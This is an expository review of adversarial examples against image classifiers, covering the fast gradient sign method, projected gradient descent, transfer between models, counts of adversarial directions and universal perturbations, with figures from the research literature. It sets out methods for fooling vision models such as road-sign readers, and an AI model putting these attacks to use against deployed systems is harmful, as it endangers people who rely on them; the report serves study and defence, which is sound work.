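# Whether adversarial examples against vision systems form broad transferable families

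## What an adversarial example is and five senses of "family"

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered to make a machine-learning model get it wrong, even though its correct label has not changed. In computer vision it is usually a photograph with slight changes to its pixels. In the best-known case, a person still sees a panda in the altered photograph, but the network classifies it as a gibbon with high confidence. Researchers have studied such images since 2013. Some worry that attackers could use them against face recognition or self-driving cars. Others are more interested in the errors as evidence that a network can score well on ordinary test photographs without having learned what people assume it has learned.

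An image altered to fool one network often fools a second network that was not used to make it, so the errors seem to come in groups. Whether one such image is evidence of many more depends on whether "more" means other alterations of the same photograph, other photographs, other networks, other lighting, or other kinds of attack.

### The classifier and the budget

An image classifier takes a picture as a list of numbers, x, and returns one label, f(x), from a fixed set. In CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny colour photographs in ten classes, each picture has 3,072 numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel. A loss function L(θ, x, y) measures how badly the output of a model with parameters θ fits the correct label y. The lower the probability the model gives y, the larger the loss. Training adjusts θ to lower the average loss over many pictures, whereas an attacker keeps θ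 fixed and changes x to raise the loss on that picture.

The first formal definition comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They looked for the smallest change r that makes the model give a chosen wrong label l:

minimise ‖r‖₂ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every pixel of x + r still in the valid range.

Most later work turns the problem round. It fixes a maximum size ε, the perturbation budget, and asks whether any change δ within the budget makes the model err:

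f(x + δ) ≠ y for some δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The double bars stand for a norm, a rule for measuring the size of a change. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2020) explains that the ℓ0 norm counts how many pixels differ, the ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, however many values change.

The most common ℓ∞ budget for colour images is 8/255. An ordinary digital image stores each colour channel of each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, and this budget lets the attacker raise or lower each number by at most 8. A red value of 120, for example, may end up anywhere from 112 to 128. A change of 8 is about 3 per cent of the full range, but the attacker may change every pixel at once. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used this budget on CIFAR-10 in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial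 Attacks*, and Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026) were still using it in *Off the Rails*, on the camera images of self-driving software.

Some definitions don't require the change to be small. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) requires only that the input resemble a valid one to a human. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) doesn't require even that, and includes a photograph of an apple in a mesh bag, taken on purpose to confuse a model. On this view, the perturbation budget serves to label images. An altered image that stays close enough to a labelled one keeps its label, so researchers don't have to pay someone to look at it. Goodfellow calls the resulting contest a "toy game", useful for basic research but a poor model of real attackers, who have no reason to stay within a norm bound.

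### Computing an attack

The simplest attack takes a single step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, named it the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)).

The gradient ∇ₓL gives, for each pixel value, the rate at which the loss changes as that value increases. The sign function keeps only the sign of each rate, so every pixel value moves by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss.

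To explain how such small changes can alter the answer, Goodfellow and his co-authors started with a linear model, which multiplies each of n pixel values by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights have average magnitude m, the attack shifts the sum by ε·m·n. With 3,072 values and a budget of 8/255, the shift is about 96 times m, though each value moves by only about 3 per cent of its range. They argued that deep networks behave linearly enough for small changes to add up in the same way. On the handwritten digits of MNIST, one of their networks misread 89.4 per cent of the images altered by this method, with ε = 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1.

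Projected gradient descent repeats the step with a smaller size α:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y))).

Here xᵗ is the image after t steps, and Π moves any value outside the budget back to its edge. Because the attack computes a fresh gradient at each step, it can follow a curved loss surface. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to resist attack, and it labelled 87.3 per cent of clean images correctly. Its accuracy was 56.1 per cent under the one-step method and 45.8 per cent under twenty steps of projected gradient descent with the same budget, so an attack may fail only because it is weak.

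### What the attacker knows and wants

Both formulas use the gradient, so computing them requires the model's parameters. An attacker who has the parameters has white-box access, and one who doesn't has black-box access. Some authors still call the access black-box when the attacker can send the model images and read its answers. *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) calls that case grey-box and uses "black-box" only for attackers who learn nothing from the model.

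Such an attacker can still train or download a different model and compute an attack on it, hoping that the attack will also fool the original. The model used to compute the attack is the surrogate model, the one under attack is the target model, and the attack transfers if it fools the target. Mądry and colleagues show how much the surrogate matters. A seven-step attack computed on their defended network itself left it with 50.0 per cent accuracy. The same attack left it with 64.2 per cent when computed on a separately trained copy, and did hardly any damage, leaving 86.0 per cent, when computed on a copy with no defensive training.

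Attackers also differ in their goals. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce one chosen label. Goodfellow gives the example of an intruder trying to get past face recognition at the door of a secure building. The system must mistake the intruder for someone with permission to enter, so being mistaken for a random stranger doesn't help.

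On the defending side, the main method is adversarial training, which means training the model on adversarial examples. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as two nested problems:

minimise over θ the average, across the data, of [the maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ in the budget].

The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is ordinary training. If the inner maximum were small for every image, no permitted attack could work. In practice, nobody computes the exact maximum for a deep network. Researchers approximate it with projected gradient descent.

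### The observations of 2013 and 2014

Szegedy and colleagues expected the details of a successful perturbation to be specific to one training run. To test this, they split MNIST's 60,000 training digits in half and trained a network of the same design on each half. They then altered test digits until the first network misread all of them. The second network misread only 5.9 per cent of the altered digits, though this was more than the 2.4 per cent it misread with random noise of about the same size. When they enlarged the alterations by about two thirds, the second network misread 43 per cent, compared with 2.7 per cent for noise.

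From the beginning, adversarial examples made for one model also fooled others, but unevenly. Among six models compared on MNIST, the error rate on examples made for a different model ranged from 2 per cent to 87 per cent, depending on the pair.

"Intriguing properties of neural networks" speculates about the shape of the set of adversarial examples. It describes them as "pockets" that random sampling would hardly ever hit, and suggests that they might lie near almost every image, just as rational numbers lie near every real number.

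Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy rejected that picture a year later. They moved an MNIST digit both ways along the direction given by the fast gradient sign method and recorded the network's scores. The network gave wrong answers over long unbroken stretches. Their linear account predicts this, because a perturbation only has to be large enough and point somewhat along the gradient, and a great many directions do. They also used the account to explain transfer, arguing that models trained on the same task end up with similar weights. As evidence, they reported that when a deep network and a simple linear classifier both misclassified an example made for the deep network, the two models chose the same wrong digit 84.6 per cent of the time.

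A plot along one line through one digit is weak evidence that adversarial examples occupy regions. Tabacof and Valle (2015), in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, tested this more broadly, using 125 adversarial images for each of three classifiers. They added random noise to each image, a hundred times at each strength, and checked whether the classifier still gave the wrong label. Moving the images completely out of the adversarial region took considerably stronger noise than the alteration that had made them adversarial. Labels were even more stable around the unaltered images. The results show that the adversarial images were not isolated points, at least for these classifiers. Later work measured how large the regions are.

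### Five senses of "family"

In this report, a family is a set of adversarial inputs that one rule describes. The early papers already mixed several rules. Zhang and colleagues separate three, according to whether an attack carries over to other models, other images, or other physical environments. We need two more, one for the neighbourhood of the original image and one for different kinds of attack.

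An attacker has a photograph x of a stop sign and white-box access to a model, A, that reads road signs. Using projected gradient descent with a budget of 8/255, the attacker finds a perturbation δ that makes A label x + δ as a speed-limit sign. What other failures should we expect?

**Around one image.** The photograph and the model stay the same, and the perturbation varies. If δ belongs to a family in this sense, A also errs on x + δ′ for many other perturbations δ′, such as a slightly weaker version of δ, δ with added noise, or a mixture of δ and another successful direction.

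**Across images.** The attacker subtracts the original photograph from the adversarial one to get δ, then adds δ to other pictures, such as a second stop sign in the rain, a yield sign and a pedestrian crossing. A misclassifies most of them. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) showed that a single barely visible pattern can make a strong image classifier err on most natural photographs.

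**Across models.** Model B, which another company trained with a different design, also misclassifies the unchanged file x + δ. This is the usual meaning of "transfer", and it is the sense that matters to an attacker who cannot access the target's parameters. A stricter version would require B to output "speed limit" too, rather than just any wrong sign.

**Across conditions.** The attacker prints the altered picture, fixes it to a post, and photographs it while driving past, from an angle, at dusk, and slightly out of focus. A still gets it wrong. Every step between the file and the new photograph changes pixel values, often by more than 8 in 255, so a perturbation that depends on exact values is unlikely to fool A.

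In a family **across attack types**, the model's weakness carries over from one type of attack to another, but δ does not. Small pixel changes fool A on this stop sign, so A should also fail when someone rotates the sign by a few degrees, covers part of it with a printed patch, or changes a handful of pixels by a large amount. Serban and colleagues' main distinction is between perturbations by noise and perturbations by geometric transformation, such as rotation and shifting. If the weakness is shared, a defender who trains the model against one type of attack should also protect it against the others.

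All five senses of "family" come in degrees. For example, a perturbation may work on 30 per cent of other photographs or on 95 per cent, and it may transfer only to models closely related to A.

### Why one sense does not imply another

*The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) gives a thought experiment in which adversarial examples form a family in one sense but not in another. Suppose two models read road signs accurately, but model A uses only the upper half of each photograph and model B only the lower half. An attack on A then needs to change only the upper half. If x + δ lies clear of A's decision boundary, the surface where its answer changes, then small variations of δ also lie beyond the boundary, in as many independent directions as the upper half has pixel values. These variations form a very large family around one image, but none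 of them fools B, because B's input has not changed.

The problem can remain even when both models see the whole picture, as real models usually do. Tramèr and colleagues trained a linear and a quadratic model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and attacks transferred between the two more than 60 per cent of the time. They then changed two pixels at the centre of each image so that their values had opposite signs for a 3 and matching signs for a 7. The quadratic model can identify the digit by multiplying the two values, but the linear model cannot use this signal and still relies on the digit's shape. Both models remained easy to fool, the linear one by the usual gradient attack and the quadratic one by changing the signs of the two pixels, but neither attack worked on the other model. Because the dataset is artificial, the experiment shows that this can happen but not how often it does.

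The same two half-blind models show that a perturbation can transfer across images without transferring across models. If A is linear, adding δ shifts its scores by the same amounts on every photograph. If that shift is large enough to put "speed limit" ahead on every photograph, A misclassifies every other sign, while B's output stays the same because B uses only the lower half of the image. A milder version of this happens with real driving software. *UniAda* (2026) tested perturbations computed on one driving model, CILRS, on another, CILR, and those from all three attack methods it compared transferred weakly.

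Perturbations can also transfer between models without being universal across images. *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) computes a new perturbation for each image, and these perturbations still transfer to other models, much more strongly to other ResNets than to different architectures. The senses involving physical conditions and attack types can also hold or fail separately from the others. A pattern could fool every model that receives the digital file but fail once printed, and a model fooled by small pixel changes could still classify a sign correctly when it is rotated.

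Several senses sometimes hold at once. *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models* (2025) describes a single perturbation that works across microscope images of tissue. It cut the accuracy of the model it was computed on to 12.27 per cent. It also cut the accuracy of two other models, from 97.23 to 25.52 per cent and from 96.42 to 48.69 per cent.

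## How large the set of adversarial inputs around one image is

Tabacof and Valle's noise test showed that adversarial images have other adversarial images around them, but not how many. The size of such a set can be measured by the number of independent directions in which an attacker can change a photograph and still fool the model, or by the share of all changes within the budget that would fool it. A set can be large by the first measure and tiny by the second, just as a sheet of paper extends in two directions but fills almost none of the room it lies in. Most of the measurements are of directions.

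Directions are independent here if they are orthogonal, meaning at right angles to each other. An adversarial subspace is a set of directions around an image whose combinations also fool the model. Its dimension is the largest number of mutually orthogonal directions it contains.

### Counting directions with the gradient

Tramèr and colleagues made the first direct count in 2017, with a method they named the Gradient Aligned Adversarial Subspace. It treats the loss as linear near the image, so a perturbation r raises the loss by g·r, the inner product of r with the gradient g. Suppose a rise of γ is enough to make the model err, and the attacker may move an ℓ2 distance of at most ε. Moving straight along the gradient raises the loss by ε‖g‖, the most any permitted change can achieve. If that is more than γ, the attacker can move in a direction somewhat away from the gradient and still make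 the model err.

To find how many orthogonal directions are close enough to it, write each perturbation as ε times a vector u of length 1. The perturbation works if

g·u ≥ α‖g‖, where α = γ/(ε‖g‖).

So α is the fraction of the best possible rise that the attacker needs. (The paper's text has this ratio upside down, which would mean fewer directions at larger budgets.) The largest number of orthogonal unit vectors that can all meet the condition is

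k = min(⌊1/α²⌋, d),

where d is the number of pixel values and the half-brackets mean rounding down.

The upper limit comes from Bessel's inequality, which says that the squared inner products of g with a set of orthogonal unit vectors add up to at most ‖g‖². Each of the k vectors contributes at least α²‖g‖², so k is at most 1/α². It is also at most d, because a d-dimensional space has only d mutually orthogonal directions. An attacker can reach this limit by choosing k perpendicular axes whose span contains g and rotating them together within that span until g makes the same angle with each. The inner product of g with each axis is then ‖g‖/√k, which is at least α‖g‖ as long as k is at most 1/α².

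For example, if the gradient has length 2, the budget ε is 5 and the required rise in loss is 2, a step straight along the gradient raises the loss by 10. The attacker needs only a fifth of that, so α is 0.2 and 1/α² gives 25 directions. Doubling the budget to 10 lowers α to 0.1 and raises the count to 100. Because the count grows with the square of the budget, a reported number of dimensions is hard to interpret without its ε.

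"Subspace" is a slightly loose word for this set. In the linear approximation, any mixture of the 25 directions with positive weights, rescaled to length ε, also raises the loss by at least γ, but a mixture with all negative weights lowers it. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), by Tramèr and a partly different group of co-authors, notes that the unchanged image isn't adversarial either, and that the set is better described as a cone whose dimension changes with ε.

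### Where the figure of 25 dimensions comes from

The linear approximation gives only candidate directions, so Tramèr and colleagues checked the resulting perturbations on the network itself. For each MNIST digit, they tried several values of γ and kept the one that gave the most successes. They also drew random points from the space spanned by the successful directions. All perturbations were limited to an ℓ2 norm of 5.

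| Pair of networks | Directions that fool the source | Directions that also fool the target | Random points that fool the source | Random points that fool the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 44.28 | 24.87 | 99% | 89% |
| Convolutional | 15.18 | 2.24 | 80% | 63% |

The direction counts are averages over digits, and the most vulnerable digits had over 200 directions on the fully connected source network. The linear account predicts success rates as high as 99 per cent only for mixtures with mostly positive weights, because half of the vectors in the span point against the gradient.

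The paper's abstract gives the dimension as about 25, and Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, still cite it as "on the order of tens at MNIST scale". But the exact figure, 24.87, is the average number of directions shared by two fully connected networks with layers of 300 units. The same procedure found about two shared directions for the convolutional pair, which is closer to the networks people use on photographs.

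The perturbation budget of 5 was also very large. Johnson and Rim put the ℓ2 length of a typical MNIST image at about 9.2, so the budget is more than half that length. On one of the fully connected networks from 2017, the decision boundary was on average only 1.64 away in the adversarial direction. By the square rule, halving the budget would reduce the number of directions from 44 to about 11.

The count depends on the search method too. Tramèr and colleagues also tried a convex optimisation that stays inside the region where the network is exactly linear. It found 2.58 directions per digit on the fully connected source, of which 0.45 transferred. All of these numbers are lower limits, because each search may miss some directions.

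Larger models can have more adversarial directions. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* extended the count to the ℓ∞ norm, using perturbations that move every pixel value up or down by the full budget. The construction uses regular Hadamard matrices, which are square tables of +1s and −1s, to decide where each perturbation follows the sign of the gradient and where it goes against it. For 100 orthogonal perturbations, each needs to follow the gradient's sign at only 55 per cent of the pixel values. Tramèr and his co-authors tested up to 100 directions on each of 500 photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. On Inception v3, a standard classifier, they found more than 50 directions for 30 per cent of the photographs.

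On a copy of Inception v3 that had been adversarially trained with one-step attacks, a gradient-based count of adversarial directions came out at zero for about 80 per cent of photographs and at 90 or more for most of the others, at budgets of 10 and above on the 0-to-255 pixel scale. Such a count can be zero even where adversarial examples exist, because the training had curved the loss surface close to each photograph, so that the gradient there no longer pointed towards the errors. A one-step attack on this model produced an error rate of 26.6 per cent, but the rate rose to 64.8 per cent when the attacker took a small random step before computing the gradient.

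### How small a subspace can be and still contain an attack

In *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023) tested whether randomly chosen sets of directions contain an attack, using networks for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each image, they picked a random subspace, often just a random subset of the pixel values, and ran projected gradient descent within it.

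On ImageNet, success fell substantially only when the attacker controlled less than about a tenth of the 150,528 input dimensions. Below that, a larger budget could make up for the lost dimensions at a predictable rate. If V is the subspace and X the whole input space, the success rate depends almost entirely on one quantity,

ε · (dim V / dim X)^(1/q),

where q is 1 for an ℓ∞ budget and 2 for an ℓ2 budget. (In general 1/p + 1/q = 1 for the ℓp norm. The ℓ1 norm doesn't follow the rule cleanly.) An attacker who controls a random tenth of the pixel values therefore needs ten times the ℓ∞ budget to do as well as before, or about 3.2 times the ℓ2 budget.

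A linear classifier behaves the same way. Under an ℓ∞ budget, an attacker who can change only a random tenth of the pixel values can shift the score by a tenth as much on average. Under an ℓ2 budget, the maximum shift is proportional to the square root of the sum of the squared weights, which shrinks only by a factor of √10. Godfrey and colleagues take the close fit as support for the linear account that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed in 2014.

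Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2023), in *Origins of Low-Dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, proved that a low-dimensional subspace must contain attacks under certain conditions. They consider a two-class model that classifies an image x by the sign of a score f(x). The margin of an image is f(x) divided by the length of the gradient of f, which estimates the distance to the decision boundary. A subspace is "adversarially viable" if, for all but a small share δ of images, the projection of the unit-length gradient onto it has length at least c. If f is smooth enough and the perturbation budget ε isn't too large, the fraction of images that an attacker can flip inside such a subspace is at least the fraction with a margin below cε/2, minus δ and the share of images where the gradient is very weak.

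A random subspace of k dimensions out of d captures about √(k/d) of the gradient's length, so the theorem is consistent with the experiments on how success scales under an ℓ2 budget. Dohmatob and colleagues illustrate the effect with a linear classifier on normally distributed data. In 10,000 dimensions, a typical data point has length 100. A random subspace of 100 dimensions captures about a tenth of the gradient's length, and a perturbation of length 10 within it is enough to change the classification of about 68 per cent of the points on one side of the boundary.

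The theorem guarantees an adversarial perturbation in the subspace only under certain conditions. If the subspace is orthogonal to the gradient and f is convex, no perturbation inside it works at any size. The proofs for neural networks cover only those whose weights are random or have moved very little from their random starting values. For a fully trained network that separates handwritten 0s from 8s, the evidence is experimental, and the measured success rates stayed above the theoretical minimum. The theorem also allows k = 1, where many images share a single adversarial direction, known as a universal perturbation.

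At small budgets, attacks are spread unevenly over the input space. Johnson and Rim derived seven directions for each MNIST image from the weights of a convolutional network and the pattern of units that the image activates. They then attacked the network with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, using an ℓ2 budget of a tenth of the image's ℓ2 norm. The attacks succeeded on 28.01 per cent of images. When Johnson and Rim removed the part of each perturbation that lay in these seven directions, the success rate fell to 9.20 per cent. Removing seven random directions lowered it only to 25.42 per cent. Most of the attacks' effect therefore came from less than 1 per cent of the 784 input dimensions.

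The difference in budget probably explains much of the contrast with the 2017 counts. A tenth of a typical image's length is about 0.92. At that budget, the 44 directions found at a budget of 5 would shrink to one or two, if the square rule held across these different networks. Many directions work only when the budget is several times the minimum an attack needs. Near that minimum, the attacker has to stay close to the best direction.

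### Regions measured without the linear approximation

Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, directly measured how far an image can be moved in different directions before a network changes its answer. For each of 100 CIFAR-10 images, they searched for the shortest perturbation that changed the answer, then for the shortest one orthogonal to it, and so on up to 50. They then moved outward in 100 random directions within the space spanned by these perturbations until the label changed. They tested ResNets, a common design for image classifiers, with and without adversarial training.

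The distance to the boundary grew smoothly and more slowly than the number of dimensions, with most of the growth in the first few. The boundary was usually not much farther away between the measured axes than along them. On the ordinary network, even the fiftieth perturbation was hard to see. Adversarial training moved the boundary outward and flattened it, and perturbations became visible from about the twentieth. The results are strong evidence against the isolated pockets that Szegedy and colleagues suggested in 2013, at least for the images and networks tested.

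Paiton and colleagues left out directions in which the boundary lay beyond the valid range of pixel values, so their results don't show that the boundary is close in every direction of the subspace. For the ordinary network, as few as 40 per cent of the sampled directions remained. Some exclusions are expected if the set is a cone, since about half of all random directions in the subspace point away from the nearest boundary. The search also stopped at 50 dimensions, under 2 per cent of the 3,072 in a CIFAR-10 image, because of the computation required.

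The wrong answers also varied within one subspace. Several wrong classes lay close to a typical image, and adversarial training increased the variety for eight of the ten original classes. A large set of untargeted attacks around one image can therefore consist of smaller sets of targeted ones.

Sampling cannot rule out non-adversarial images between the sampled points. In *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples*, Dimitrov, Singh and colleagues (2020) solved this problem by constructing regions proven to contain only adversarial images. Their method, PARADE, first runs an ordinary attack many times and fits a box around the results, with a lowest and a highest value for each pixel. A verifier then passes the whole box through the network, layer by layer, and computes limits on the output scores. If these limits guarantee that the wrong class always scores highest, the entire box is adversarial.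 If not, PARADE trims the box where that helps most and tries again.

PARADE found its largest regions from pixel changes on a CIFAR-10 network with about 62,000 neurons, under an ℓ∞ budget of 0.008 (about 2/255) on a scale from 0 to 1. The attack succeeded on 25 of 60 correctly classified test images, some with more than one wrong label. PARADE produced a certified region for all 36 combinations of image and wrong label, and the median region contained about 10^573 images. For combinations of small rotations, scaling and shearing on a smaller CIFAR-10 network, the median was over 10^599.

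Dimitrov and colleagues also showed that random sampling can miss parts of a region where most images don't fool the network. They used an older method to build 24 regions of rotated, scaled and sheared digits, and in random tests an average of 95.5 per cent of the images fooled the network. Then they examined a small box in each region, at the corner nearest the original digit. In 14 of the 24 boxes, fewer than half of the images fooled the network, and in nine of those none did. The 99 per cent that Tramèr and colleagues measured in their spanned space is also a sampled rate, so that space could contain similar corners. Certification is limited too, because the verifiers don't scale to ImageNet.

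### Many dimensions and almost no volume

A region can contain 10^573 images and still be a tiny share of the images the budget allows. With whole-number pixel values, a budget of 2/255 leaves up to five choices for each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, which gives up to 5^3072 images, or about 10^2147. The certified region would then be about one part in 10^1574 of the total. The full adversarial set around the image is certainly larger than this one certified box, so its share is larger too.

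The linear approximation allows a better estimate. Among all perturbations of length ε, the successful ones form a cap on a sphere, centred on the gradient direction. A lemma in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) relates the height of such a cap to its volume in high dimensions. Rearranged, it gives the share of perturbations that succeed as roughly

1 − Φ(α√d),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. In the earlier example, α was 0.2 and the cap held 25 orthogonal directions. For an MNIST digit with 784 pixels, α√d is 5.6, and about one perturbation in a hundred million succeeds. For an ImageNet photograph with 150,528 values, α√d is about 78, and the share is below one in 10^1300. The number of orthogonal directions is 25 in both cases.

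*A combination of noise and bilateral filters* (2026) also argues from everyday experience with these models that adversarial examples do not fill much of the space around an image, since a few samples of random noise would then be enough to find one. Random search also does badly in experiments. Johnson and Rim moved MNIST digits along random vectors at up to three times the budget of their main attack and fooled the network on only 1.88 per cent of images.

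An attack can be easy to compute even if adversarial inputs fill only a small volume around the image. Across image datasets of many sizes and several network designs, *The Role of Input Dimensionality* (2026) found that adversarial examples became easier to construct as the number of input dimensions rose. The linear account explains both the small volume and this trend, because small changes along the gradient add up over the pixels, while those of random noise largely cancel. The trend may have other causes in real networks, and the study does not determine how much of it comes from high-dimensional geometry and the data rather than network design.

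Having many adversarial directions therefore makes the family broad for some purposes but not others. An attacker with gradients and budget to spare can choose among dozens of directions to meet a further requirement, such as leaving part of the image unchanged. Sensor noise isn't guided by gradients, so its chance of producing one of these errors depends on the fraction of the space they fill, which is close to zero. So a tester who adds random noise to a photograph a million times and sees no errors has learned very little about how many directions an attacker could use.

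## When one perturbation fools a model on many images

An attacker who follows the gradient around one photograph needs to have that photograph first. With a universal perturbation, the attacker computes one fixed change v in advance and adds it to every picture. The usual measure of v is its fooling rate, the probability that it changes the model's answer on an image x drawn at random from some distribution of images:

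fooling rate of v = P( f(x + v) ≠ f(x) ).

The change v counts as universal if it stays within the perturbation budget, ‖v‖ ≤ ε, and its fooling rate exceeds a level set in advance, such as 80 per cent. The rate also depends on the distribution of images, so a perturbation that works on holiday photographs may do little to X-rays. It measures how often the model's answers with and without v differ, regardless of the correct label. Some papers instead count errors against the correct label or report the share of accuracy lost, so percentages from different papers are often not comparable.

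### The first universal perturbations

Seyed-Mohsen Moosavi-Dezfooli and three co-authors gave this definition in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, along with a simple search for v. The search starts with v = 0 and takes a set of photographs one at a time. If v doesn't yet fool the network on a photograph, the search finds the smallest extra change that would move the altered photograph across the nearest decision boundary, and adds that change to v. If v then exceeds the budget, the search shrinks it to the limit. After several passes, v fools the network on most of the set.

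Perturbations computed from 10,000 ImageNet photographs, with an ℓ∞ budget of 10 on the 0-to-255 scale, had fooling rates on 50,000 other photographs ranging from 77.8 per cent for VGG-19 to 93.7 per cent for VGG-F. The rate for ResNet-152, the deepest of the six networks, was 84.0 per cent. All six date from 2015 or earlier, so these rates are not a guide to current models. Even 500 photographs, which can cover at most half of ImageNet's thousand classes, were enough to produce a perturbation that fooled GoogLeNet on more than 30 per cent of unseen images.

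A network has many universal perturbations. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues shuffled the photographs and ran the search again, they got different ones, and the cosine between any two of five perturbations was at most 0.1. This variety makes the weakness hard to train away. They trained VGG-F further on images carrying ten universal perturbations, then computed a new one for the retrained network. It fooled the network on 76.2 per cent of images, down from 93.7 per cent before the extra training. After a second round of training the rate was 80.0 per cent, and more rounds didn't help.

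The perturbations also fooled other networks, on between 39 and 74 per cent of images. The one computed on VGG-19 fooled each of the other five networks on more than half of the images.

### Why one change can work on thousands of photographs

Let r(x) be the smallest perturbation that changes the network's answer on x. It meets the decision boundary at a right angle, so its direction is the boundary's normal near x. If the normals at different images were unrelated, no single perturbation v could line up with many of them, and the best universal perturbation would have to be about as long as a random one that fools the network. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimated that length at roughly √d·‖r(x)‖, where d is the number of pixel values. This length is about 20,000 for most ImageNet photographs, but their universal perturbations had an ℓ2 length of only 2,000.

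To see how the normals were arranged, the researchers collected them from many images into a matrix and computed its singular values, which measure how strongly the normals concentrate along each of a series of orthogonal axes. For CaffeNet, an early ImageNet network, the values fell quickly from one axis to the next, whereas they fall slowly for random directions. Most of the normals therefore lay close to a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the image.

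They then tested whether this subspace matters for attacks. A random vector of length 2,000 fooled CaffeNet on 10 per cent of images. A random vector of the same length drawn from the subspace spanned by the first 100 axes fooled it on nearly 38 per cent of images not used to find the axes. The universal perturbation fooled it on 85 per cent.

A rough calculation gives about the same middle figure. If 20,000 is √d times the distance to the boundary, that distance is about 50. A random vector of length 2,000 in 100 dimensions typically has a component of about 200 along any one direction, and its component towards the boundary would exceed 50 about 40 per cent of the time. The same calculation predicts almost no success for a random vector in the whole image space, but the measured rate there was 10 per cent. Some images must therefore lie much closer to a boundary than the typical one.

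The rest of the gap, from 38 to 85 per cent, comes from choosing a direction that points towards a boundary for most images at once. No such direction exists in a linear model with two classes, because images of one class have to move one way along the shared normal and images of the other class have to move the opposite way. In a model with a thousand classes, such a direction can exist, because v can push nearly all images towards a few classes. In GoogLeNet, a universal perturbation moved most images into a small number of dominant labels, though nothing in the search favours particular labels. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggest that these labels occupy large regions of the image space.

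### Perturbations computed without a model

If the shared directions come from the data, an attacker might find one without using a network. Tramèr and colleagues tried this on handwritten 3s and 7s. They took the difference between the average 3 and the average 7, then moved every 3 towards the 7s along this direction, and every 7 towards the 3s, by an ℓ2 distance of 4.

| Model | Accuracy on clean digits | Accuracy on shifted digits | Meets the sufficient condition |
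|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% | Yes |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% | Yes |
| Fully connected | 99.3% | 43% | Yes |
| Convolutional | 99.9% | 76% | No |

The shift works on a linear model because it moves each class half the distance toward the other's average. Both averages then sit at the midpoint, where the model's average score is the same for 3s and 7s. Tramèr and colleagues treat each of the other models as a fixed set of features followed by a linear classifier. They proved that the shift fools such a model on at least some images if two conditions hold. First, the classifier's weights must point at least partly along the line between the two class averages in feature space, by a margin much larger than the model's error rate. Second, the shift in pixels must move the features mostly along that same line.

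In the experiments, every linear or quadratic model that failed the first requirement was also inaccurate, so all accurate linear and quadratic models for this task will share the weakness. The convolutional network fails the second requirement but still misread 24 per cent of the shifted digits, so the theorem doesn't explain the result for the kind of network closest to those used on photographs.

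The shift isn't strictly a universal perturbation, because the attacker has to know whether the image is a 3 or a 7 to choose its sign. It is also large, at over 40 per cent of a typical MNIST image's length. Some of the shifted digits show a faint trace of the other digit, though a person can still read them. A version for all ten digits, which changed each pixel by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, left accuracy ranging from 2 per cent for a linear model to 66 per cent for a convolutional one.

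Procedural noise is a family of formulas that graphics programmers use to make natural-looking textures. Generating the patterns requires neither a model nor labelled images. Co, de Maupeou and colleagues (2018), in *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks*, tested two kinds. Perlin noise gives winding bands, with settings for two wavelengths, the amount of detail and the frequency of the bands. Gabor noise gives patches of stripes, with settings for their size, spacing, angle and number of directions. They drew 1,000 random patterns of each kind and added each one to 5,000 ImageNet photographs, with an ℓ∞ budget of 16 on the 0-to-255 scale.

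Inception v3 misclassified 22.3 per cent of the unaltered photographs. Noise that randomly moved each pixel value up or down by 16 raised the median error only to 27.0 per cent. The median Gabor pattern raised it to 49.1 per cent and the median Perlin pattern to 57.7 per cent. The best Perlin pattern, generated from only four parameters and without gradients, raised it to 73.2 per cent.

The same patterns tended to succeed on all five networks in the study. Adding one Perlin pattern to clean photographs raised the error rate from 29.4 to 86.7 per cent on VGG-19 and from 20.1 to 45.9 per cent on an adversarially trained Inception-ResNet, the most resistant of the five.

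These averages hide large differences between photographs. Many were misread under nearly every pattern and many others under hardly any, so an error rate of 58 per cent doesn't mean that each photograph has a 58 per cent chance of being misread. Some of the photographs that were nearly always misread must be ones the network got wrong even without a pattern, since Co and colleagues counted errors against the correct label.

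### Building separate attacks from shared directions

A fixed perturbation gives up some success on each image in return for working on many. Patracone, Anquetil and colleagues (2024), in *Linear Modeling of the Adversarial Noise Space*, proposed a compromise. They learn a set of directions v₁, …, vₖ from a whole dataset, then build the perturbation for each image by mixing them:

δ(x) = c₁(x)·v₁ + … + cₖ(x)·vₖ.

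The directions are the same for every image, and only the weights c change. A universal perturbation is the case with one direction and a constant weight. The class-means shift also has one direction, but the sign of its weight depends on the class.

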